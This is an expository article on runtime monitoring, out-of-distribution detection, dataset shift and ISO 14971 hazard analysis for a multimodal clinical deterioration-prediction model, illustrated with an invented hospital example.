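# Runtime Monitoring and Out-of-Distribution Detection for Multimodal Clinical Decision Support

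## The decision-support system and what a runtime monitor does

A clinical decision-support system is software that turns patient data into advice for the people giving care, such as a diagnosis to consider, a drug interaction to avoid or an estimate of risk. These systems have long been used to estimate which hospital patients are about to get worse. Staff across NHS England do this with the National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2), a points score computed from vital signs. NEWS2 does not include age, frailty or laboratory results, and according to *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* it generates many false positives. Models fitted to hospital records do somewhat better. In a review by Linnen and colleagues, cited in *MultiCardioNet*, clinicians had to assess 4.9 alerts from statistical or machine-learning models for every true case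 of deterioration, compared with 7.1 alerts from points scores.

Some newer models combine several types of input, called modalities: signals recorded over time, images, and tables of laboratory results and demographics. Each added modality provides more information, but it also adds a device, a data feed and another way for a prediction to go wrong unnoticed. A runtime monitor is software that checks such a model, called the primary model, during use and can raise an alarm about a prediction that staff should not trust.

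### One patient, one score

In an invented example, a system scores 400 monitored patients in a single hospital every hour, making 9,600 predictions a day. Each score is the estimated probability that the patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. One of the patients is a 71-year-old woman with pneumonia. Her bedside monitor records heart rate, breathing rate, oxygen saturation and blood pressure. A radiographer took a chest X-ray at 09:20, and the laboratory reported her blood results at 06:40. At 14:00 the system gathers these data under her record number, converts the units and passes the data to the primary model. Her score therefore uses monitor readings a few minutes old, an X-ray nearly five hours old and blood results more than seven hours old.

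Hospitals already run pipelines of this kind. COMPOSER is a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous organ failure caused by the body's response to infection. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* describes its platform, which tracks patients through admission, discharge and transfer messages and extracts their data every hour through FHIR, a standard interface for health records. COMPOSER uses laboratory results, vital signs and other record entries, but not images.

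In the invented model, a neural network called an encoder turns the woman's signals into an embedding, a list of 128 numbers that represents them. A second encoder turns the X-ray into 512 numbers. Training gives similar numbers to inputs with similar implications for the prediction, though individual numbers may not correspond to anything a radiologist would name. The table of laboratory results and demographics is already a list of 30 numbers and needs little more than rescaling. The model joins the three lists into one of 670 numbers, about three quarters of them from the X-ray. A final network converts these into a probability of 0.22, and the ward screen shows 22% beside the woman's name. If the ward reviews everyone above 15%, a nurse now calls a doctor. This clinical alert concerns the patient, whereas an alarm from a runtime monitor concerns the prediction and could equally accompany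 a reassuring score of 3%.

Fusion is the step at which a model combines its modalities. *Fusion of medical imaging and electronic health records using deep learning* (Huang, Pareek and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 17 studies and sorted them by where this step happens. In early fusion, developers join the inputs, or features already extracted from them, into one list and train a single model on it. In intermediate fusion, which Huang and colleagues call joint fusion, the encoders and the final network train together, so errors in the final prediction also adjust the encoders. Late fusion keeps a complete model for each modality and combines their predictions, for instance by averaging. Eleven of the studies used early fusion, and no strategy was best across all clinical problems. The choice also determines what a monitor can read. With late fusion, it can compare the prediction from the X-ray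 with the prediction from the signals, but intermediate fusion, which the invented system uses, produces only embeddings before the final prediction.

MedFuse (Hayat, Geras and Shamout, 2022) is an architecture of the intermediate type. It feeds 17 clinical variables from intensive-care records, sampled every two hours, to a two-layer LSTM, a network that processes a sequence step by step and carries a memory forward. The LSTM's last state is an embedding of 256 numbers. A ResNet-34, a standard image network, turns the chest X-ray into 512 numbers, and a further layer reduces these to 256 so that the two embeddings match in length. MedFuse then passes the embeddings one after the other to another LSTM, rather than joining them end to end. This LSTM processes the clinical embedding first and updates its state with the X-ray embedding, and a final layer converts that state into a prediction.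 Hayat and colleagues trained each encoder separately and then adjusted the whole network together. When a patient has no X-ray, the sequence has one element instead of two.

On test patients with both kinds of data, MedFuse reached an AUROC of 0.865 for death in hospital, meaning that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor 86.5% of the time. The best network that joined the embeddings end to end reached 0.827, although the 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly. For monitoring, the more important result is that MedFuse still produced scores in the usual format when Hayat and colleagues gave it only these patients' signals, though the AUROC fell to 0.833. Most cases in the full mortality test set had no X-ray; only 26.2% came with one. The invented system differs from MedFuse in having a table branch and in joining its embeddings end to end,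 so it has to fill the 512 places when there is no image. It uses a fixed list of numbers learned in training, as some of the comparison models in Hayat and colleagues' study did.

### What a runtime monitor reads, and when

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes runtime monitors as fault-tolerance mechanisms that continuously check the inputs, behaviour and outputs of a machine-learning component and can trigger mitigation. The paper applies them to an aircraft camera system that locates the runway, but the definition carries over to a hospital ward with little change. In the invented system, a monitor on the inputs could catch a breathing rate of zero in a patient with normal oxygen saturation, or an abdominal film filed as a chest X-ray. A monitor on the embeddings could compute how far the woman's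 512 image numbers lie from those of the training images. A monitor on the outputs could flag a predicted risk that goes from 5% to 60% and back within three hours.

In *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues point out that checking one modality is not enough when a model has two data sources, and that analysing both together requires a fusion step that may introduce its own errors. They sketch a heart-disease system that uses much the same mix of data as the invented system: cardiographs, ultrasound images of the heart and a table of patient information.

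Monitors also differ in time scale. A monitor that checks single cases has to return its result before the 14:00 score reaches the screen. A monitor that checks the stream of cases compares a recent batch, such as all patients from the past two weeks, with an earlier one, and can detect a change too small to notice in any individual. If the laboratory recalibrates an analyser and every creatinine result rises by 5%, no single result will look odd, but the average will rise.

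Single-case and stream alarms call for different responses. After a single-case alarm, the system might withhold the score (abstention), show it with a warning, or ask staff to repeat a measurement, with NEWS2 as the fallback in the meantime. COMPOSER takes a similar approach, rejecting cases that look unfamiliar because of a data-entry error or an unusual patient. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* gives reasons for this approach that include differences between hospitals in their patients and missing data, and users' tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output. A stream alarm rarely helps current patients, but it gives the team that maintains the model a reason to investigate.

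Neither kind of monitor replaces testing before release, in which developers run the model on held-out cases with known outcomes and estimate how often it will be right on similar ones. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues argue that developers cannot sample in advance every input a deep network will receive, whereas runtime verification takes its test cases from the running system. Those cases do not yet have known outcomes. At 14:00 nobody knows whether the woman with pneumonia will be in intensive care tomorrow, so the monitor must rely on surrogates such as the distance between embeddings. In a periodic audit, staff can compare a quarter's scores with what happened to the patients and establish that the model has got worse, but the finding comes months too late for most of those patients.

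### Sensitivity, false-alarm rate and AUROC

A monitor's sensitivity is the share of untrustworthy predictions that it flags. Its false-alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of sound predictions that it flags. If 200 of a day's 9,600 predictions are untrustworthy, and a monitor flags 150 of them along with 470 of the other 9,400, its sensitivity is 150/200, or 75%, and its false-alarm rate is 470/9,400, or 5%. Most alarms will still be false, because 470 of the 620 flagged predictions are sound. In *Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced veterinary diagnostics*, Pacholec, Flatland and colleagues (2025) interpret sensitivity as the safety gained, the share of missed cases as the hazard that remains, and the false-alarm rate as the performance given up.

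Sensitivity and false-alarm rate both depend on the threshold at which the monitor raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more bad predictions but also flags more good ones. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots sensitivity against false-alarm rate at every possible threshold, and AUROC is the area under it. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad case has a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting half. For example, if three bad cases score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and four good ones score 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the bad case scores higher in ten of the twelve possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means the scores separate bad cases from good ones perfectly.

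AUROC is convenient for comparing methods because it needs no threshold, but it is a poor guide to performance on the ward, where alerts depend on one. COMPOSER has an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.945 in emergency departments, but at the threshold that gives it 80% sensitivity, about one alert in five is correct.

### Unfamiliar inputs and changing populations

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is unlike the model's training data. A detector computes an OOD score, which is higher for inputs less like that data, and flags the input if the score reaches a threshold. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023), in *Unmasking the Chameleons*, write this rule as f(x) ≥ λ, where x is the patient's record, f the score and λ the threshold. OOD inputs are called near-OOD if they differ slightly from the training data and far-OOD if they differ greatly.

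Their experiments on two large intensive-care databases, eICU and MIMIC-IV, show how much that difference matters. For far-OOD, they treated one database as familiar and the other as foreign. For near-OOD, they split a single database, for example by treating patients over 70 as familiar and younger ones as foreign. One typical detector separated the two databases with an AUROC of at least 0.965, but on the age split it scored 0.500 in eICU, which is chance, and 0.568 in MIMIC-IV. A monitor validated only on large differences may therefore be useless for detecting the subtle ones that a hospital is more likely to encounter.

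Researchers apply these labels differently. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) uses brain MRI scans as the familiar data in one of its benchmarks, and classes CT scans of the same patients' brains as near-OOD and heart and abdominal scans as far-OOD. It classes scans from a withheld model of MRI scanner as "covariate-shifted in-distribution" data because the diagnosis to be made is unchanged, whereas other researchers call such a scanner change OOD. The disagreement is mostly about terminology, since Gutbrod and colleagues also hold that detecting these shifts can be just as critical in medicine, and a hospital that buys a new scanner will want to know that its images have changed.

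OOD describes a single case, but changes can also affect the whole population. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) classifies these population-level changes by what changes and what stays fixed. X denotes the inputs and Y the outcome.

- **Covariate shift** is a change in the inputs, P(X), while the risk for any given set of inputs, P(Y | X), stays the same. The hospital takes over a neighbour's orthopaedic wards, and the average monitored patient becomes fifteen years younger.
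- **Label shift** is a change in how common the outcome is, P(Y), while patients with the outcome look as they did before. An outbreak of a familiar infection doubles the rate of sepsis.
- **Concept shift** is a change in P(Y | X), the relation between inputs and outcome. The hospital sets up a rapid-response team that treats fast breathing at once, and patients with the same readings now deteriorate less often.

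Label shift can worsen a model's calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, without changing its AUROC. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model trained where 10% of patients have sepsis and then moved to a hospital where 20% do. If nothing else differs, then by Bayes' theorem, every patient's odds of sepsis rise by the same factor, (0.20/0.80) ÷ (0.10/0.90) = 2.25. A score of 30% that was correct at the old hospital corresponds to a true risk of about 49% at the new one. The AUROC stays the same because the order of patients from low to high risk does not change.

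Concept shift is harder to detect. If the inputs look the same as before, no monitor that checks only inputs can detect it, so someone has to compare predictions with outcomes.

Real events seldom fit one category of shift. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* compares the three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the three weeks after. The share of patients generating sepsis alerts each day rose from 9% to 21%, while the number of patients in hospital fell by 35%. The mix of patients, the frequency of severe infection and the meaning of an abnormal reading could all have changed at once, and the alert counts are not enough to tell these changes apart. This fits the conjecture in *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* that types of shift usually occur together.

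Some changes that sound important barely affect the data. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* reports no data shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, which detects heart damage. It does report a shift at another hospital, caused by a change in how often doctors ordered two other kinds of test.

Slow change can make a model less accurate even without a pandemic. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* evaluates a sepsis model trained on admissions from 2008 to 2010. Of 100 intensive-care patients admitted from 2017 to 2019, 11 would have sepsis and 89 would not. The model would miss one more of the 11 and wrongly flag seven more of the 89 than it would have in 2008 to 2010.

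### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

Suppose the hospital replaces its portable X-ray machine. The new images are sharper and have a different contrast, so the OOD score of the woman with pneumonia rises well above the threshold. The primary model still detects the shadow in her right lung, and 22% is a fair estimate of her risk. The alarm correctly flags the image as out of distribution, but staff would be mistaken to conclude that the prediction is wrong.

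A man of 58 in another bed is bleeding internally. His pulse would normally be racing, but he takes a beta-blocker, a drug that holds the heart rate down. The table of laboratory results and demographics has no column for medication. His inputs resemble those of hundreds of stable patients, so his OOD score is low, and the model puts his risk at 4%. Six hours later he is in intensive care. The risk estimate was wrong because patients bleeding as he was deteriorate far more than 4% of the time. His outcome alone does not prove this, since 4 in 100 patients with a true risk of 4% will deteriorate. If no other monitor flags the prediction either, it is a silent failure.

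Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, measured how much the inputs that are out of distribution differ from the inputs a model gets wrong. They defined a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is correct, and simulated a perfect OOD detector, one that rejects every foreign image and accepts every familiar one. When the foreign images showed kinds of object the model had never learned, so that all its answers on them were wrong, the perfect detector still missed more than 7% of the model's errors in most experiments, because the model also made mistakes on familiar images. When the foreign images were altered versions of familiar ones, the detector missed more errors and also rejected many correct answers. In one example, brightening the images cut accuracy from 94% to 80%, so a strict detector would reject the brightened images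 even though the model classified four in five of them correctly.

The pictures were small everyday photographs, so the percentages do not transfer to chest X-rays, but the reasoning does. Guérin and colleagues conclude that developers should judge monitors by the errors they catch. That is sound advice for testing, where the right answers are known, but a doctor on the ward at 14:00, looking at an image from the new machine, cannot yet tell whether the model has handled it correctly. Earlier test results from the old machine are weak evidence that it has. An OOD score is available at that moment, so it is worth computing, provided nobody reads a low score as a sign that the prediction is right.

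## Listing the failures and choosing a monitor for each

An OOD score covers only some errors, so a team needs to know which failures could harm a patient before it chooses monitors. Medical device manufacturers identify these failures with a hazard analysis. The standard for this work is ISO 14971, *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (ISO, 2019), which the International Organization for Standardization confirmed as current in March 2025.

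### From a failure to a harm

ISO 14971 defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes people to one. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Risk control covers the decisions and measures that reduce a risk to a specified level or keep it there. The standard requires manufacturers to set criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify an acceptable level.

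*Medical Devices — Guidance on the Application of ISO 14971* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2023), the Indian edition of ISO's guidance, illustrates the chain with an insulated wire inside a device. The insulation cracks (probability 0.01) and falls off (0.10), and the user switches the device on (0.10) and then removes the cover (0.10). Multiplying these gives P1, the probability of the hazardous situation, which is 1 in 100,000. P2 is the probability that the situation leads to a particular harm, here 0.01 for a burn and 0.001 for death. The probability of each harm is P1 × P2, so a fatal shock has a probability of 1 in 100 million.

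A risk score cannot injure a patient directly. *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), traces most software harm to wrong, late or missing information, and so to what people do or fail to do because of it. This can happen even when the software works as designed, as it did when the model gave the bleeding man a risk of 4%.

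### One row in full: an X-ray from the wrong patient

Suppose the 09:20 X-ray filed under the name of the woman with pneumonia shows the man in the next bed. The radiographer took both X-rays on a portable machine and picked the wrong name from a list. The man's lungs are clear, so at 14:00 the woman's score is 9% instead of 22%. That is below the ward's 15% limit for review, so no nurse calls a doctor.

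The failure is choosing the wrong name, and the hazard is incorrect information about the woman's risk. The hazardous situation begins when staff rely on a score of 9% when her risk is 22%. The possible harm is respiratory failure that earlier treatment would have prevented.

All the probabilities below are invented. Each applies to cases in which the earlier events have already happened.

| Event | Probability | How the hospital could estimate it |
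|---|---|---|
| The X-ray under a patient's name shows someone else | 0.001 | Count past corrections in the radiology archive |
| Nobody corrects the error before the system uses the image | 0.5 | Check how long past corrections took |
| The patient's correct score would be above 15% | 0.10 | Read the score log |
| The wrong image brings the score down to 15% or less | Unknown, so 1 | Swap X-rays between held-out patients |

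The last entry follows a cautious rule in the Bureau of Indian Standards guidance, which allows a manufacturer to set an unknown probability to 1. IMDRF suggests the same for the probability of software failure, because there is no broad agreement on how to estimate it.

P1 is therefore 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.10 × 1, or 5 in 100,000 X-rays. If the hospital takes 100 chest X-rays a day from its monitored patients, the hazardous situation arises about twice a year. Suppose that 10% of these patients then need emergency intensive care that earlier treatment would have prevented, and 3% die. The probabilities of harm are 5 per million X-rays for intensive care and 1.5 per million for death.

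The Bureau of Indian Standards guidance gives example scales for severity and probability. The severity levels are negligible, minor, serious, critical and catastrophic (death). The probability levels are improbable (below one in a million), remote, occasional, probable and frequent (one in a thousand or more). Death from a wrong X-ray is thus catastrophic and remote. If the manufacturer's criteria accept a catastrophic harm only when it is improbable, the manufacturer has to reduce this risk.

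The result depends on the unit. The guidance allows probabilities per use, per device, per hour of use or within a population. The same deaths come to about 1.6 per 100 million hourly scores, which is well within the improbable range, or 0.05 per hospital per year, which is frequent. A manufacturer should therefore choose the unit before estimating probabilities, and should also calculate the expected number of deaths. At one hospital, this cause would lead to a death about every 18 years, but across 300 hospitals using the system it would lead to about 16 a year.

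The manufacturer can replace the cautious 1 with a measurement. It takes 1,000 held-out patients who score above 15%, replaces each one's X-ray with a randomly chosen patient's, and finds that 400 now score 15% or less. With 0.4 in the table, the probability of death falls to 0.6 per million X-rays, or between six and seven deaths a year across the 300 hospitals. Random swaps only approximate real mix-ups, which tend to involve neighbours on the same ward, who may have similar illnesses.

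Risk controls have an order of priority: safer design, then protective measures, then information for users. A safer design would have the X-ray machine take the patient's identity from a wristband barcode, so that nobody picks a name from a list. A runtime monitor is a protective measure. It could compare each new X-ray with the patient's earlier ones and hold it back if it seems to show a different person. Information for users might be a small copy of the X-ray beside the score, with a reminder to check it.

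If barcodes prevent four in five mix-ups, deaths across the 300 hospitals fall to about 1.3 a year. A monitor that catches 80% of the remaining wrong films would prevent roughly one more death a year, provided staff correct every film it catches. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, it would also flag five correct films a day in each hospital, or nearly 550,000 a year in all. If staff can check each alarm by comparing two films for ten seconds, the false alarms would take about 1,500 hours a year. That may be worthwhile, but calling a doctor to the bedside for each alarm would not be.

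ISO 14971 also requires manufacturers to look for new risks that a control introduces. Here, a false alarm removes a good X-ray from the woman's score, which may make the score less accurate. The mix-up needs a second row because her X-ray may be in the man's record, where it raises his score and sends a doctor to the wrong bed.

### Eleven failures and their monitors

ISO published ISO/TS 24971-2, a specification on applying ISO 14971 to devices that use machine learning, in June 2026 (ISO, 2026). It does not cover large language models or generative AI. According to its final draft, *Medical devices* (SIST, 2026), from the Slovenian standards body, it adds no new process or requirements. The draft recommends a team that includes machine-learning developers, IT and usability specialists, and people who know the clinical workflow. A developer may need to hear from radiographers that they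 pick names from a list, and can tell them how much one wrong film can move the score, which they may not know.

*Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), by the certification organisation NSF, identifies the 15-row table of hazards as the most useful part of the specification. The hazards include poor data quality, bias and users' excessive trust. NSF also notes that the specification mentions thresholds for detecting drift but doesn't work them out, so manufacturers have to set their own.

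A hazard table of that kind begins with what could cause harm. To choose monitors, a team also needs to know what sign each failure leaves in the running system. The table below lists these signs for the invented system.

| Failure | Observable sign | Monitor | What the monitor misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or late modality | No X-ray on file, or blood results from yesterday | Check that each input is present and recent | Old data with a new timestamp |
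| Corrupted measurement | A breathing rate of zero with normal oxygen saturation | Limits on single values and on combinations of values | A plausible wrong value, such as a potassium of 4.1 when the true value is 6.4 |
| Wrong patient or misaligned times | Identifiers or times that disagree, or an X-ray unlike the patient's earlier ones | Identity and time checks, and comparison with earlier images | A wrong film with matching identifiers, if the patient has no earlier X-ray |
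| Unfamiliar disease or population | An embedding far from those of the training cases | OOD score | A new disease that looks like a familiar one |
| Changed scanner or device | A new model name in the image file, or a shift in all images from one machine | Device check, and OOD scores grouped by machine | Whether predictions on the new images are worse |
| Conflict between modalities | A clear X-ray beside rapidly falling oxygen saturation | Agreement check between modalities | Inputs that agree but mislead in the same direction |
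| Reliance on one modality | A score that hardly changes when the signals or the table are removed | Repeat predictions with one input left out | Whether the reliance is justified for this patient |
| Confident error on a familiar case | Often none | Estimate of the prediction's uncertainty | Errors to which the estimate assigns low uncertainty |
| Gradual drift | Average inputs or scores that move over several weeks | Comparison of recent cases with a reference period | Changes too small, or in too few patients, to stand out from normal variation |
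| Changed clinical practice | A different rate of deterioration among patients with the same score | Comparison of scores with outcomes | Harm that occurs before enough outcomes are known |
| Software fault | Missing scores, or a new score for an unchanged test case | Test cases with known scores, run every hour | Faults that the test cases do not trigger |

The rows overlap. The wrong X-ray could trigger the comparison with earlier images, and it could also appear as a conflict, because clear lungs do not fit the woman's breathing rate. If the man in the next bed had pneumonia too, there might be no conflict to find, but his X-ray would probably change her score less.

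Staff can measure a rate for only some of these failures. The Bureau of Indian Standards guidance distinguishes random faults, such as a part wearing out, from systematic ones, which appear whenever a particular combination of conditions arises and otherwise stay hidden. For example, an error in converting units might affect only results from a second laboratory that handles weekend samples. The hourly test cases would miss it, even at the weekend, unless one of them used that laboratory's format. Because the probability of systematic faults is so hard to estimate, the guidance advises manufacturers to focus on preventing them.

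### Failures that only outcomes reveal

A label-free monitor doesn't use patient outcomes, which limits how well it can detect some failures, however much the monitor is improved. The clearest case is concept shift, which, as Guan and colleagues define it, leaves the input distribution, P(X), unchanged.

The primary model is fixed, so its inputs determine its embeddings and scores. A monitor that reads the inputs, embeddings and scores therefore computes some function of the inputs, g(X). How often g(X) crosses the alarm threshold depends only on P(X). If a shift leaves P(X) unchanged, the chance of an alarm after the shift is the monitor's ordinary false-alarm rate. Changing the threshold or choosing a more elaborate g does not help, because the same reasoning applies to every function of X.

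Suppose the hospital closes its unit for patients who are too ill for the ward but not ill enough for intensive care. Before the closure, 200 of every 1,000 patients with a score of 20% deteriorated within 24 hours. Now 300 do. Patients' readings at the time of scoring look the same as before, and the scores have their usual spread, but a score of 20% now understates the risk.

The team can detect the change from outcomes fairly quickly. Among 100 patients who score 20%, about 20 should deteriorate, with a standard deviation of 4 if their outcomes are independent. A count of 30 is 2.5 standard deviations too high, which is a good reason to investigate. Guan and colleagues describe monitoring with known outcomes as raising an alarm when a measure such as accuracy or AUROC falls too far below its validation value. But as with label shift, AUROC may stay the same while calibration gets worse,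 so the team has to check both.

The same limit applies to single patients. If the bleeding man and a stable man have identical inputs, a monitor that reads only those inputs must treat them alike. A monitor that also reads the prescription list could flag every patient who takes a beta-blocker and has a falling blood count, without waiting for an outcome. The limit depends on what data the monitor receives, so adding a data source may help more than refining the detector.

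Real changes in practice sometimes alter the inputs too. After the unit closes, some patients who would have left the ward stay there and get worse, and their later readings may shift the averages. Label-free monitors can detect such shifts, but a team cannot count on this. The dependable safeguards are to compare scores with outcomes and to have someone tell the team when the hospital changes how it treats patients.

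### Deciding which monitors come first

A hospital cannot build all of these monitors at once, and staff could not respond to all their alarms. Which to build first depends on the system's intended use. IMDRF treats two otherwise identical products as different devices if their intended contexts of use differ. For the invented system, the intended use might be to estimate the 24-hour risk of death or intensive care in monitored adults, so that ward nurses can use the estimate alongside NEWS2 to decide which patients a doctor should review.

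IMDRF gives a contrasting example, software that searches health records for people with prediabetes and shows doctors only those above a threshold. People below the threshold may never be reviewed, which IMDRF counts as a possible source of later harm. It still rates several risks as low because the work is not urgent, doctors have time to check the basis for each result, and routine care offers other chances to find the condition. The invented system also leaves patients below its threshold unreviewed, but a patient it misses may be in intensive care the same day.

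Failures that can do harm within hours, and that staff can correct within minutes, should therefore be monitored first. Among these, a stopped data feed comes before a wrong X-ray because it affects every patient. If laboratory results stop arriving at 03:00 and nobody notices, the system will have produced 2,000 scores from ageing results by 08:00. A check on the age of each result is easy to build, and staff know what to do when it raises an alarm. Checks for impossible readings and mismatched identities are nearly as simple.

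Monitors for unfamiliar inputs and for conflicts between modalities take longer to set up, since each needs a reference set and a tested threshold. A new scanner is partly an exception, because the hospital knows when it will arrive and can run its images through the model before using any of them for patient care.

Drift develops over weeks, so a day's delay in detecting it does little harm. The hospital still needs to record outcomes from the first weeks of use, because without that baseline the team may be unable to tell whether a poor result a year later reflects a change or was there from the start.

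The order changes if managers use the average score of all 400 patients to plan next month's staffing. The wrong X-ray lowers the woman's score by 13 percentage points but the average by only 0.03, so an identity check would barely improve the plan. A two-point drift in every patient's score would move the average by two points, so the drift monitor should come first.

Suppose the ward starts taking patients off continuous monitoring when they score below 5%. A falsely low score would then stop the readings that might have corrected it. IMDRF asks whether software creates a single point of failure, and this software could, unless nurses keep taking observations by hand. Before adopting the new rule, the ward would need monitors for the failures that can make scores too low.

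## Checking each input before the model uses it

Checks on age, identity and impossible readings, together called the input gate, run before the primary model computes a score, so the system can still leave out a bad input or ask staff to replace it. In the invented system, every input goes through six checks, in this order.

| Check | Example of a failure | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Is the input present? | No blood pressure reading has arrived | A rule |
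| Is it recent enough? | The latest X-ray is three days old | A rule |
| Is it from the right patient? | The record number in the image file belongs to someone else | A rule for identifiers, and a trained model to compare an X-ray with earlier ones |
| Is it in the right units? | The laboratory sends creatinine in mg/dL and the model expects µmol/L | A rule |
| Is it physiologically possible? | An oxygen saturation of 104% | A rule |
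| Is its quality adequate? | Movement swamps the ECG, or the X-ray cuts off half a lung | Rules or formulas for signals, and usually a trained model for images |

Checking units before ranges prevents false alarms. A creatinine of 1.1 mg/dL is normal and equals 97 µmol/L, but if a range check in µmol/L ran first, it would treat the value as 1.1 µmol/L, which is not credible, and reject a good result. A range check also cannot replace the unit check. A glucose of 18 is dangerously low in mg/dL and high in mmol/L, and hospitals see both, so the software has to read the unit to tell them apart.

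An input's age should be measured from when staff drew the blood or took the image. The laboratory reported the blood results of the woman with pneumonia at 06:40, but if a nurse drew the sample at 05:30, the results describe her condition at 05:30. The invented system accepts signals up to ten minutes old, blood results up to 24 hours old and X-rays up to 48 hours old. Its developers can test the 48-hour limit on held-out patients who had two X-rays by giving the model the older X-ray and measuring how much worse the scores become.

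Fixed rules need no training data, and a nurse can immediately see why one rejected an input. A trained model makes errors of its own and needs its own testing, so it is worth using only where nobody can write the rule down. *Making AI Algorithms Safer*, an account of the sepsis model COMPOSER by its developers, compares this kind of protection to a circuit breaker that cuts the power when someone plugs a 100-volt appliance into a 220-volt socket. COMPOSER rejects unfamiliar cases and labels them indeterminate. Fixed rules are still useful alongside it because they can show what is wrong with an input.

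### Signals: a loose sensor or a cardiac arrest

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. A pulse oximeter shines red and infrared light through a finger and estimates oxygen saturation from how much of each the blood absorbs. Every heartbeat pushes more blood into the finger, so the oximeter also records a pulse wave. Movement and poor contact spoil both signals. A signal-quality index is a number computed from a short stretch of signal, such as ten seconds, to estimate how usable that stretch is.

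One ECG index runs two beat-detection programs on the same stretch, one of which is more sensitive to noise. It divides the number of beats that both programs find by the number that at least one finds. If one finds 12 beats and the other 15, and 11 of these coincide, the index is 11/(12 + 15 − 11), or 0.69. A clean recording scores close to 1. Another index measures the share of the signal's power between about 5 and 15 Hz, where the main spike of a heartbeat has most of its power. Shivering muscles add power above that range, so the share falls when the patient shivers.

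In pulse oximetry, the perfusion index is the pulsating part of the infrared signal divided by the steady part. If the steady part is 1.00 and the pulse adds 0.02, the index is 2%. Cold fingers can bring it well below 1%, where the saturation reading is less reliable. Movement makes successive pulse waves look different, so software can also correlate each wave with the average of recent ones. All these indices are formulas with a threshold, but developers can also train a classifier that combines several of them.

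These indices measure how closely a signal resembles a normal heartbeat, which a failing heart may not produce. In ventricular fibrillation, a lethal rhythm, the ECG is chaotic and can score as badly as a very noisy recording. A gate that discarded every low-scoring ECG could therefore discard one that shows a cardiac arrest. A second sensor usually helps to distinguish ventricular fibrillation from noise.

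| ECG | Pulse wave at the finger | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Flat, with poor electrode contact | Regular | Detached lead |
| Flat, with good electrode contact | Absent | Cardiac arrest without electrical activity |
| Chaotic | Regular | Movement or muscle noise |
| Chaotic | Absent | Ventricular fibrillation |
| Regular | Absent | Loose probe, cold hand or inflated blood pressure cuff, or an arrest in which the heart has electrical activity but does not pump |

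Many bedside monitors test electrode contact by passing a tiny current through the electrodes, since a break in contact raises the resistance. The software cannot settle every case. As the last row shows, a loose probe and a heart that has stopped pumping can look the same to these two sensors, so someone has to look at the patient. The gate may remove a doubtful signal from the hourly score, but it must never silence the bedside monitor's own alarm.

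The gate should also record how much of a signal is missing. *MuteBench* (Zheng, Kan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the loss of a whole channel from a gap within a working one. Its software gives each recording two masks, one showing which channels are present and the other which time steps are valid. In a test on 12-lead ECGs, filling in the missing data with a generative model improved classification when the leads had gaps, but lowered AUROC when whole leads were absent. It may therefore be reasonable to fill a gap of a few seconds, but not to generate an entire lead.

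### X-rays: the file header and the picture

Hospitals store X-rays as DICOM files, the standard format for medical images. Each file has a header with fields for the patient, the time, the type of imaging, the body part, the view, and the make and model of the machine. Rules can check these fields against the primary model's input requirements. Another field specifies whether the lowest pixel value means black or white. Software that ignores this field may give the model an inverted image, with white lungs and black bones.

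A rule that checks the view of a chest X-ray should accept portable X-rays as well as standard ones. For a standard X-ray, the patient stands facing the detector and the beam enters through the back. Patients who are too ill to stand usually have a portable X-ray taken from the front, which makes the heart look larger. A rule that accepted only the standard view would reject X-rays from many of the patients most likely to deteriorate. The developers should train the model on both views and use the rule to reject side views.

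Headers can also be wrong. If a radiographer takes an abdominal film with the machine still set for chests, the header will list the body part as chest and the rule will accept the image. Catching this error requires a model that analyzes the image itself. *Deep-Learning–Based Pre-Diagnosis Assessment Module for Retinal Photographs* (Yuen, Ran and colleagues, 2021) describes a check of this type, which assesses whether a retinal photograph is good enough to grade and which part of the retina it shows.

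To build a learned quality score for chest X-rays, developers could ask radiographers to label several thousand images as adequate or inadequate, then train a network to predict the label. The threshold for rejecting an image matters as much as the network. RetCAD, a commercial system that grades diabetic eye disease, scores the quality of each retinal photograph from 0 to 100 and marks those below 25 as not analysable. *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues, 2025) compared these scores with an ophthalmologist's ratings of photographs of 260 eyes. The two broadly agreed, but the photographs that the ophthalmologist called uninterpretable had an average RetCAD score of 32, above the cut-off.

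Some learned checks need no examples of bad images. *AdverX-Ray* (Caetano, Viviers and colleagues, 2025) trains a network on X-rays from one model of machine to detect images from any other. The network scores 64 small patches of an X-ray and averages the results, which takes about three milliseconds. Its average AUROC across five machine models was 0.962, but when one kind of error (false alarms or missed images from other machine models) was held to 5%, the other averaged 19.7%.

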